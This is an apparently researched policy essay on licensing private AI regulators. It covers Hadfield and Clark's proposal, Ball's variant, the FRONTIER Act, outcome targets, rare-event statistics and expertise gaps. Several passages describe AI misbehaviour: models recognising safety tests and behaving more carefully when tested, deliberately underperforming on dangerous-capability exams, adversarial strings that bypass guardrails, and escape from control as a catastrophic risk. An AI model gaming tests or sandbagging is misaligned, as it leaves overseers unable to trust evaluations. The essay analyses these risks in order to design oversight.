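# Whether governments need deep AI expertise to supervise licensed private AI regulators

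## How licensed private regulation of AI is meant to work, and the objection to it

In a regulatory market, government licenses private organisations to regulate an industry and requires its companies to buy oversight from one of them. Government sets the results it wants, such as a ceiling on accidents or fraudulent transactions, and the private regulators work out how to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed the general model in a 2017 book. She then applied it to artificial intelligence with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate.

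*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released in December 2019, uses commercial drones as its test case. Attackers can fool a drone's software by slightly altering what it sees, and somebody has to check that the defences work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, is the fullest version of the proposal. By then, the large models behind chatbots had replaced drones as the pressing case.

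Licensed private regulators are meant to fill an expertise gap, the difference between what a government knows about AI systems and what it would need to know to regulate them well. The main objection is that a government that knows too little to write rules for AI may also know too little to tell a good private regulator from a bad one.

### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark think that current AI governance fails in two ways. One, which they call the technical deficit, is that the rules do not specify in operational terms what a developer's system has to do. Ordinary product safety rules are routinely that specific. In Canada, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No government has written a comparable test for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Fairness alone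 has several statistical measures, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The European Union's AI Act and the voluntary American risk framework both call for companies to identify and manage risks but do not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would supply the missing detail, but so far those bodies have supplied procedures instead. The main international standard for managing AI requires a business to adopt a responsible AI policy and document its objectives, and lets the business choose them.

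Even a detailed industry standard would not remove what Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit, in which political choices are handed to people whom voters cannot vote out. Engineers write the standards, and most of them work for the companies that will adopt them. This did little harm with steam boilers, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But people disagree about how much bias a hiring tool should be allowed to show, and courts and legislatures exist to settle such disagreements.

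In a regulatory market, government still chooses the results that regulation must achieve, which answers the democratic complaint. Competing firms funded by investors invent the tests and controls, and this is meant to answer the technical complaint.

### One developer's path through the scheme

Hadfield and Clark's worked example involves a developer that is about to release a large general-purpose model and a government worried that such models could help terrorists make biological weapons.

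The government first sets an outcome target, which is a result it requires without saying how to reach it. The target can be a number or a principle. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests the principle that a model must not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a bioweapon above the risk that existing non-AI tools already pose. The government also announces when it expects to issue licences and the date by which every frontier model developer must have a contract with a licensed private regulator.

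Firms then apply for licences. In this example, they would be specialists in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to see whether it can be made to do harm. The licensing agency, which Hadfield and Clark picture at first as a group of experts, assesses whether each applicant's methods warrant "high confidence" that a model will withstand state-of-the-art attempts to extract help with such weapons. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and state of the art, and they revise their view as they see more applicants, though firmer metrics may come later.

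An AI developer compares the licensed private regulators on cost and efficiency and signs a contract with one. That regulator sets requirements, tests the model and, with the government's authorisation, can collect fines. The developer is in good standing with the government as long as it is in good standing with its regulator, and it pays penalties if it has no regulator. It can switch to a competing regulator, but in theory it cannot find a more lenient one, because every licensed regulator has to meet the same outcome target.

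Developers pay their private regulators, and a regulator that skimps on scrutiny to save money or win clients may well be the cheapest and most agreeable on offer. Government therefore audits the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark give examples from other fields: officials could sample bank transactions for money laundering, or work out how much one private regulator's clients contribute to excess car accidents. For bioweapons, where there is no accident rate to consult, they rely on the expert group, which would keep re-examining each licensee's systems and performance.

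If a private regulator fails its audit, the agency can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. If the licence is suspended or revoked, the developers it regulates must find another regulator. Hadfield and Clark therefore want each field to have several licensees and want it to be easy to switch between them, since no agency can credibly threaten to close the only private regulator in the market.

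Parts of this system already exist. Hadfield points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules, whereas in a regulatory market the government would measure regulators' results.

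### A voluntary variant

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), by the American policy researcher Dean Ball, borrows this structure, with credit to Hadfield and Clark, but lets developers choose whether to take part. A developer that opts in to certification by a private regulator receives a safe harbour from tort liability, so people harmed by a user's misuse of its model cannot sue the developer unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator audits the developer once a year, and a government commission periodically audits and re-licenses the private regulator.

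Under Ball's proposal, when the commission revokes a private regulator's licence, every developer that regulator certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid private regulators with a reputation for leniency. Ball concedes that this is a blunt instrument. It also works only if someone at the commission notices the leniency or a disaster reveals it.

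The variant requires expertise at a different point from the original. Ball's private regulators publish their own technical standards, and lawmakers might set numerical targets for them only later, once there is data on real incidents. Early on, the commission has no outcome to measure, so it has to decide from an application whether a firm is technically able to do what it promises. Ball wants the review to focus narrowly on that question. He would prefer the federal government to do this rather than the states, partly because it has more of the relevant expertise. That preference is sensible, but it is odd in a scheme that is supposed to need little government expertise.

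### The objection in three steps

Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Government lacks the knowledge to regulate AI developers directly.
2. Supervising the private regulators of AI takes the same knowledge.
3. So the scheme presupposes what it was meant to replace: a government able to run a regulatory market would not need one, and a government that needs one could not run it.

The claim that government lacks the knowledge is weaker than it seems, and Ball himself doubts it. He writes in a footnote that the British and American AI Safety Institutes, by most accounts, hired able experts despite public pay scales and slow recruitment, so he leaves hiring off his list of problems specific to government. He argues instead that agencies adopt new technology late, legislatures underfund them, and a single regulator attracts lobbying from every interest group that AI threatens.

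Hadfield defends a stronger form of the claim. She argues that hiring is only part of the problem, because most knowledge about frontier models is held by the companies that build them and protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. An agency can buy a car and crash-test it, but it cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how different training would change it, and no settled science predicts how such a model will behave. Good staff cannot overcome these limits from outside the companies.

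Private regulators, like government, are outside the AI companies. Supporters of the model reply that a private regulator has a contract with the developer, and that some of its staff will have worked at AI companies. Hadfield and Clark expect safety researchers to leave those companies and found private regulators once there is money in it. Government can then require private regulators to provide whatever data it needs as a condition of their licences. This is plausible, but government's understanding of AI would then depend on what the private regulators have managed to see and choose to explain.

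Most disputes about regulatory markets concern the claim that supervising private regulators takes the same knowledge as regulating AI directly. They include whether officials can set a sensible outcome target without understanding the tests behind it, and whether they can recognise a competent applicant. Another is whether repeat inspections, or a clever way of paying private regulators, could expose a lax one to an agency that knows little about AI. The histories of Boeing's aircraft certification and of the credit rating agencies are also relevant, because if a supervisor knew enough and did nothing, its failure is evidence about its will to act and tells us little about how much knowledge supervision requires.

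Hadfield rejects the claim that governments need deep AI expertise to supervise licensed private regulators. She argues that governments can evaluate performance without knowing which technology or process produces it, much as a passenger can tell that a train is late. She says supervisors would need "a different kind or perhaps amount of technical capacity" and would have fewer bodies to watch. This leaves open which kind of capacity she means and how much less would be enough. Her argument also depends on measuring performance well, which is easy for train delays but hard for bioweapons risk.

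In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht, who likes much of Ball's plan, reaches a conclusion close to the objection by a different argument. He expects that some future model will be dangerous enough for government to step in before its release. To spot that model, officials would have to examine the ordinary commercial ones, and so do "quite similar things to what private agencies would do". Government would end up maintaining "very similar capacities" alongside the private ones. Leicht accepts this duplication, but he worries more that politicians will see little reason to pay for public capacity once private regulators handle the daily work, and that it could atrophy.

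Leicht's argument is strictly about an emergency role for government, so readers who expect no such emergency can set it aside. The point about atrophy is harder to dismiss, because an agency that never tests a model itself may struggle to keep staff who can tell when others have tested one badly.

### What the authors concede, and why they would go ahead

In their 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark concede much of this objection, writing that oversight of private regulators "will still require governments to increase their own access to ...". The scheme might ease the problem of recruiting experts into government but does not remove it. In their earlier paper, they asked for overseers with a budget and the capacity to resist capture, the slow process by which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. They did not plainly state the need for in-house technical staff until the 2026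 article.

They would still want a market, because their main aim is to get new regulatory technology invented, not to save on civil servants. This technology includes tools that test, monitor or constrain AI systems, many of which will have to use AI themselves. Even if government could outbid the companies and hire the best engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent such tools. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. Venture capitalists can back many regulatory start-ups and expect most to fail, but a public agency that spent its budget that way would soon have to justify itself to a committee.

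This reply disputes the conclusion but not the two premises. If the purpose of the scheme is invention, a government with plenty of expertise might still want it, just as a hospital full of good doctors still buys its scanners. The reply does not save the simpler argument that licensing spares government the trouble of understanding AI.

The reply has two weak points. First, Hadfield and Clark base their view of the public sector on an argument about incentives from Hadfield's earlier book, and they do not compare the tests devised by public institutes with those devised by private firms. Second, the reply works only if recognising a good test is easier than inventing one. This is often true, but whether it is true for AI depends on the kind of expertise in question.

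### Four kinds of expertise

"Expertise" in this debate covers at least four abilities, and a government might have some of them without the others.

Design expertise is the ability to devise a new test or safeguard. An example is training one model to produce apparently meaningless strings of characters that, when added to a request, make another model bypass its safety guardrails. Few people can do this kind of work, and AI companies compete for them. It is also the expertise that a regulatory market most clearly moves out of government, because the private regulators' job is to invent such methods.

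Checking expertise is the ability to repeat a test or measurement and compare the results. China has a standard for generative AI that can be checked this way. As Hadfield and Clark describe it, a developer must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of the second. An official with the questions and access to the model could rerun the test in an afternoon. Someone must first write good questions, and a model can pass while doing harm that no question covers, but rerunning the test takes only modest skill.

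Audit expertise is the ability to examine independence, records, money and procedure, and it needs little knowledge of AI. For example, an accountant with no AI experience could do most of the work of checking private regulators for conflicts of interest. Ball expects these regulators to recruit from the AI industry, so some of their staff may have a financial stake in the companies they certify. He suggests requiring staff to sell such holdings, or capping the share of staff who come from the industry, and having the government's routine audits check for these conflicts.

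Judging expertise is the ability to tell whether someone else's test shows what it is said to show. Suppose a private regulator reports that a chatbot does not encourage users to harm themselves, after sending it a list of prompts over the internet and reading the answers. The report may be accurate but, as Hadfield points out, such a test cannot show how often real users write these prompts, or which filters and later training produced the reassuring answers. It is also hard to confirm that the company left the model unchanged afterwards. A checker who reran the prompts would get the same result, and an auditor would find the paperwork in order. Only someone who knows how companies build and run these systems would see how little the result proves. The expert group in the bioweapons example would have to make judgements like this about every applicant.

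## Setting the outcome targets

Before a licensing agency can judge any private regulator, the government has to write down the outcome it wants. Hadfield and Clark say this target can be a metric or a principle. A metric target is a number, such as a maximum rate of accidents per mile. A principle target is a standard in words, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents or maintaining public confidence in road safety.

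Metrics and principles require expertise at different stages. To write a metric, legislators must know in advance what to count, how to count it, what to compare it with and roughly what level is achievable. To write a principle, they need to know little more than what they want, but the licensing agency must later decide whether a particular private regulator has met it, and for that it needs most of the knowledge that the legislators did without.

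### An easy case: driverless cars

Car crashes are among the AI harms best suited to a metric. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars were involved in 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers would have been in about 58 such crashes over that distance, compared with about three for Waymo.

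An official can read that comparison without knowing anything about the software, which is Hadfield's point about the late train, but producing it took some skill. Americans fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own, so the company adjusts the human figure for injury crashes upwards. It also has to use the same units for both. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. Comparing the first figure for humans with the second for a driverless fleet would make the fleet look twice as dangerous when it is equally safe.

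In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported an independent check on an earlier period of driving, about 50 million miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the announcement, IIHS researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, then incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They also read the crash narratives and judged case by case whether a reasonable driver would have called the police, which they decided was true of only 22 per cent of 736 crashes. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

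A government could fix that last problem by requiring mileage data as a condition of a licence. The remaining work needs people who understand traffic statistics, and a transport ministry can hire them without competing against AI companies.

Even here, the metric becomes less useful as the cars improve. Officials in a regulatory market need to compare private regulators with one another, as well as cars with human drivers. Suppose one private regulator's clients have serious-injury crashes at Waymo's rate and another's have them twice as often. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, officials would need roughly two billion miles from each group. If they counted crashes with injuries of any severity, about 35 million miles each would be enough, because Waymo's rate for those is 0.67 per million miles. So they would probably include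 minor injuries and assume that a private regulator that is lax about minor crashes is also lax about serious ones. That assumption is reasonable for cars, but someone has to know enough to make it.

### How many clean trials a rare event requires

A government worried about a catastrophe hopes to see no events, so it needs to know what it can infer about the rate from a clean record. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

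A hundred trials without an event show only that the event rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an event, and more if even one occurs.

Checking whether a fleet of cars meets a target for road deaths is demanding but possible. The United States averages a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average. Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its totals also pool many versions of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few miles for each.

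For a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon, it is unclear what counts as a trial. If each release of a model is a trial, thirty releases without a disaster would show only that the risk is probably below one in ten per release. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million releases, which nobody will ever observe.

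If a trial is a conversation, a tester can run three million of them automatically, but the result is much less reassuring than it looks. At a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations could still produce a thousand dangerous ones. The formula also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones. But a terrorist keeps trying until he finds wording that works, and millions of ordinary questions provide no evidence about that wording. Someone with a background in biology would also have to decide which answers counted as dangerous.

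Governments therefore have to rely on proxies that happen often enough to measure and seem likely to rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. These could include a model's score on hard virology questions, the number of hours skilled attackers need to get past its safeguards, and how much further novices get in a laboratory exercise with the model's help. Each can mislead. A high virology score may mean little if the real obstacle is skill with laboratory equipment, and a low one may reflect a badly written exam. Choosing among these proxies takes judging expertise, and even specialists find it hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want "remains notoriously difficult", and finds little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

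### What the bioweapons principle leaves open

The expert group that licenses private regulators would have to define the main terms in Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons principle, including "high confidence", "state-of-the-art" and "not vulnerable". It would also have to judge whether a model increases non-state groups' existing ability to produce listed toxins. Only the list itself would be easy to settle, because the American public health agency already publishes one.

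The experts would have to replace "not vulnerable" with a statement about effort, perhaps that a competent team fails to break the safeguards after spending a set number of hours or amount of money. The target can't sensibly be that no attack will ever succeed, because skilled attackers have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards on public models. The right number of hours depends partly on facts about biology and terrorism, since a safeguard that holds for a week may stop an impulsive amateur but barely delay an organised group.

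The meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes whenever somebody publishes a new attack. If the experts define the term by a fixed list of attacks, the list will go out of date, and private regulators will prepare their clients for the attacks on it. If the experts leave the definition open, they have to follow the research closely enough to notice when an applicant's methods have fallen behind.

The comparison with what groups can already do needs a baseline, and that baseline changes as search engines, published papers and rival models improve. "High confidence" would mean that informed people are persuaded. It would not be a statistical measure, because there are no catastrophes to count and no representative sample of attackers.

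None of this makes the principle a bad one, and almost any legislator could understand it and vote for it. But the experts would decide most of what it required, and they would need to know about as much as the people whose work they were judging, even if they did not have to invent the tests.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would write such a target into law. It would require the largest developers to be assessed by independent verification organizations (IVOs), the name American bills give to such private regulators. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is a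 foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's cosponsors, calls this definition the benchmark for the IVOs' assessments.

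Weighing a model's benefits against its risk of catastrophe takes a calculation with at least four inputs: the size of the benefits, how likely they are, the size of the possible catastrophe, and how likely it is after safeguards. Suppose everyone agrees that a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the assessor simply multiplies probability by magnitude, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If the benefits are $10 billion, the limit falls to 1 per cent. The assessor would have to know which side of the limit the model is on, but no existing test can distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance of a novel disaster from a 5 per cent one.

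The definition has two odd consequences, whatever numbers are used. It allows a more lucrative model to carry more risk, even though the people exposed to the risk may not be those who benefit. It also compares total risk with total benefit, so a developer could pass while declining a cheap safeguard that would halve the danger. The Commerce Department could require such safeguards through the minimum requirements that the bill directs it to write, but its officials would have to know which safeguards are cheap and effective.

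Hadfield's own bioweapons principle, which caps the risk at the level posed by existing non-AI tools, is less demanding. It requires comparing one risk with and without the model, but not putting a value on the benefits of AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model themselves, even though they have strong reasons to release it. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, replies in effect that the science needs a broad standard, with Congress setting one public goal, writing no testing method into statute, and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Fathom is right about testing methods, because any written into statute would soon be out of date. But its argument does not help with the weighing, because better tests of a model's dangers will not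 show how many deaths its benefits are worth. Government also cannot leave the weighing entirely to others. Before granting a licence, a Commerce official, whom expert panels may advise, must find that the applicant's plan is adequate to achieve acceptable mitigation. To make that finding honestly, the official needs a view of what "acceptable mitigation" means in practice.

### Refusal rates and models that recognise tests

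China's 2024 standard for generative AI avoids this vagueness. It requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of permitted ones. It also requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking what the model generates. Hadfield and Clark cite the standard as an unusually concrete requirement, but add that nobody yet knows how it affects the quality or cost of the systems.

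The value of a 95 per cent refusal target depends on the harm. If a government wants chatbots to stay silent on certain political subjects, a refusal is very nearly the outcome it wants, and a few lapses may not matter much. For weapons, a refusal is only a proxy for the outcome, and 95 per cent is a low bar. A model that just passes may answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions. If each new attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries fourteen times is more likely than not to get at least one answer. The developer also keeps the question banks itself, so it can train its model on the questions inspectors will ask.

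The two thresholds show that governments can use numbers to settle a political trade-off. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, and the 5 per cent limit stops developers from meeting the first threshold that way. Politicians can choose the balance between safety and usefulness without knowing how a model works, although they would want advice on whether a model can meet both limits at once.

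All tests of this sort depend on a model behaving the same way under test as it does in ordinary use. By 2026, developers were reporting that their newest models often showed signs of recognising safety tests, sometimes by writing in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial. A model may recognise a test and still answer as it would have otherwise, but testers can no longer assume that it will.

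A model that is more careful when it detects a test seriously weakens the statistical evidence. Three million clean trials then put a limit only on how often it misbehaves when it detects a test. Running another three million does not help, because the error comes from the conditions of the trials. Tests of dangerous skills have the opposite weakness, because a model that deliberately does badly on a virology exam will look harmless each time an official reruns the exam.

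Regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring exhaust on the open road, where the software did not detect a test. The equivalent for AI would be to study records of real use, or to make tests so realistic that a model cannot distinguish them from real use. Both are possible in principle, but deciding whether a particular test is realistic enough again requires people who know these systems well.

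### Leaky buildings

Regulators in other fields have used outcome targets for decades, an approach called performance-based regulation. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, has argued with various co-authors that it depends on an agency's ability to specify, measure and monitor the performance it wants. Where an agency cannot measure results at reasonable cost, their work suggests management-based regulation, in which companies must identify their own risks and write plans for controlling them. The FRONTIER Act has moved towards this approach. Its standard is an outcome, but an IVO assesses a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it detects.

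New Zealand tried a principle target in its building code in the early 1990s. The code required buildings to have "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, rather than giving builders detailed instructions. Builders could choose new materials and designs, and owners could hire government-approved private certifiers to do inspections that local councils had previously done. The arrangement was close to a small regulatory market. Many homes were built with wall systems that let water in and gave it no way out, and their timber frames rotted. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at more than NZ$11 billion.

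Peter May, a political scientist who studied the affair, mainly blamed a lack of accountability, because the system gave builders and certifiers discretion without making anyone clearly answerable for how they used it. His diagnosis is one reason not to blame the principle alone. Another is a separate rule change that let builders use untreated timber, which rots much faster. Still, "adequate" had no tested meaning for the new wall systems, and the authority did not supply one in time. The homes looked sound when the certifiers approved them, and the evidence against the designs took years to appear. Moisture in a wall is much easier to measure than the risk of a bioweapon, because an inspector can push a probe into the timber.

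### Choosing goals and sharpening them

Supporters of regulatory markets have a good reply to much of this. How safe AI must be and who should bear the remaining risk are political questions, and expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to answer them. A legislature that waits to understand red-teaming before saying what it wants will leave the decision to the companies. Vague principles can also become more precise with use. Judges and juries have worked out the meaning of discrimination law through actual disputes, without a statistical formula to start from. Hadfield and Clark expect the bioweapons principle to develop in the same way.

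Political goals are distinct from technical means, but a government setting targets cannot always leave the technical questions to private regulators. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators of facial recognition all promise equal treatment of different groups. Three audit developers' training data, three run statistical tests on systems in operation, and one uses panels of people, rather like juries. One country accepts all seven, another rejects the panels, and a third rejects the audits of training data. A country may properly decide by vote whether it wants a panel of citizens to define fairness, but whether balanced training data produces a system that works equally well for everyone is a question of fact. A government that gets the answer wrong will license private regulators that miss its own target.

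Making a principle more precise also takes feedback. Courts had a steady supply of discrimination cases, and Waymo's cars add millions of miles every week. New Zealand also got feedback, but at great expense. With bioweapons, the conclusive feedback would be a real attack, which everyone is trying to prevent, so the experts would have to learn from near misses, attacks that succeed in testing and one another. They could still improve the target considerably, but the early versions would rest almost entirely on their judgement, and the first private regulators would receive their licences under those versions.

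## Judging who deserves a licence

After a government sets a target, it has to decide which firms it can trust to hold developers to that target. The FRONTIER Act describes this decision in enough detail to show what officials would need to know to make it.

The bill, H.R. 9925, had made little progress by the autumn of 2026, so its text could still change a good deal. On 9 September, the U.S. House of Representatives' record showed it still with the two committees that had received it on 23 July. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to amend it and vote on it that month (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, although eleven had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked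 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

As introduced, the bill's licensing scheme would cover developers that over the previous three years have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an IVO, which would report on the developer at least every six months. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs, supervise them and withdraw their licences.

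### What officials would have to decide

An applicant for a licence submits a plan. The plan sets out the tests and metrics the applicant will use, how it will prescribe corrective action, how its methods will keep pace with new models, and how well qualified its staff and subcontractors are. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The main duties that the bill gives to officials need different kinds of expertise:

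| Duty | Main expertise | What officials have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that an applicant is independent of the AI industry | Audit | Who funds it, and what ties its staff have to developers |
| Find every element of its plan adequate | Judging | Whether its tests would reveal a dangerous model |
| Write minimum requirements for assessments | Judging, with some design | Which methods every IVO should have to use |
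| Revoke a licence because an IVO departed from its plan | Mostly audit | Whether it did the work it promised |
| Revoke a licence because models it verified fell short | Judging | Whether the safeguards were inadequate, and who was at fault |
| Revoke a licence because the IVO's methods are obsolete | Judging | Whether newer models or attacks have outrun the tests |
| Order an assessment to reproduce a finding | Checking, which an IVO can supply | Which findings to repeat, and what a mismatch means |
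| Find an imminent catastrophic risk and restrict a model | Judging, at speed | Whether the evidence justifies stopping a release |

An experienced licensing official could do most of the audit work. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

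Judging whether a plan is adequate is much harder. Suppose an applicant proposes to test whether a model helps novices with a laboratory procedure by giving ten people the model and ten others a search engine. Even if the model raises the success rate from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, an exact significance test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect the difference only about 15 per cent of the time. The IVO would usually report, truthfully, that it found no significant effect, even though the model had quadrupled the novices' chances of success. The trial would need around 40 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

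A government statistician could spot that flaw without knowing anything about AI, but would probably miss others. For example, the novices might have used a version of the model with all its safeguards on, even though the worry was about people who get around them, or they might have had no help in getting good answers from it. To catch such mistakes, the office needs someone who has run tests like these or worked closely with people who have.

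Read literally, the word "ensure" would also exclude almost every applicant, because no assessor's plan can guarantee what a developer will do. An IVO mostly recommends corrective action, and the developer decides how to respond, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. In practice, officials would have to accept a plan that seemed likely to find the serious problems.

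The revocation rules require more judgements of this sort. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it shows that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's refusal to make them was to blame. The Under Secretary therefore has to decide whether the safeguards were inadequate, whether the recommended corrections would have worked, and which of the two organisations caused the failure. Investigators might be able to settle these questions after a disaster, but to revoke a licence before one, the Under Secretary would have to successfully challenge the IVO on its own specialism.

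An IVO must also lose its licence when changes in technology make its methods obsolete. The IVO is the organisation most likely to notice this first, but it has a reason not to report it. Officials could ask rival IVOs, but those would benefit if the IVO lost its licence, so officials would still have to know whom to believe.

The Under Secretary would see mostly documents. IVOs get access to a developer's records, staff and systems, whereas the Under Secretary gets the IVOs' reports and, on request, the materials behind them. Developers also send reports of safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The bill gives the office no right of its own to test a model.

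The Under Secretary may at any time require a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or require an IVO to prepare one, to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is a sensible way to have findings checked without employing the experts who check them. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the second assessment, and an organisation that repeats its own flawed test will probably get the same flawed result. If a different IVO reaches a different answer, somebody in the Commerce Department still has to decide which is right.

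Licensing decisions matter even more because the bill largely removes the courts as a check on IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model if the IVO was licensed at the time, unless they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. They could not sue an IVO that followed the rules but was incompetent. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter the business, since a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small testing firm. But it would also give the firm's insurer and board of directors less reason to look closely at its methods, so more of that work would fall to the licensing office.

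The bill addresses this shortage of judgement by letting the Under Secretary consult expert panels on particular catastrophic risks when issuing and revoking licences. The Under Secretary still makes the final decision, however good the panels are, and must also set the procedures for forming them.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary makes a separate, more urgent judgement about whether to restrict a dangerous model. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but need not follow the advice.

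The developer may demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The developer will bring the people who built the model. An IVO's report will help the government's case, but the Secretary may also have to act when the IVO has seen no danger, or explain why an IVO's alarm is mistaken. This is close to the emergency role for which Leicht expected government to need its own capacities.

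One clause may even discourage the government from building those capacities. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them and attach a technical assessment to the finding; otherwise, they can skip this step. A department that has done no technical preparation therefore has less paperwork to complete before issuing a final order, although it would probably find the order harder to defend in court.

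### An office without a budget

The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions section. It authorises no funds, grants no special power to hire, and has no section setting up an office. It does let the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

An earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was more generous. According to a LessWrong essay, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. It also gave most of these duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, which the newer bill never mentions. The essay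 predicts that the newer bill will produce "an unprepared, underpowered office".

That prediction may be too pessimistic, because Congress often funds an office in a separate law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee advanced another bill by Obernolte, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. The Under Secretary could borrow CAISI's staff. But CAISI had just lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and the essay's author did not expect it to work especially well in the near future.

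The timetable is also a problem. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the criteria for when a change to a model is big enough to count. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this rulemaking authority as narrow, but the rules would have to define a competent assessment of catastrophic risk, which no agency has yet done. The Under Secretary's office would also have to publish drafts and consider public comments. The GAO studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, and the quickest about a year.

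The workload afterwards looks more manageable. Few companies earn and spend enough to qualify. If there are eight of them, they and their IVOs will produce at least sixteen regular reports a year, plus extra ones when circumstances change. A few dozen capable people could read them all closely. The office would need only a small number of very good people, but a government without flexible pay struggles to hire them.

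### Lighter licences in the states, and none in Anthropic's draft

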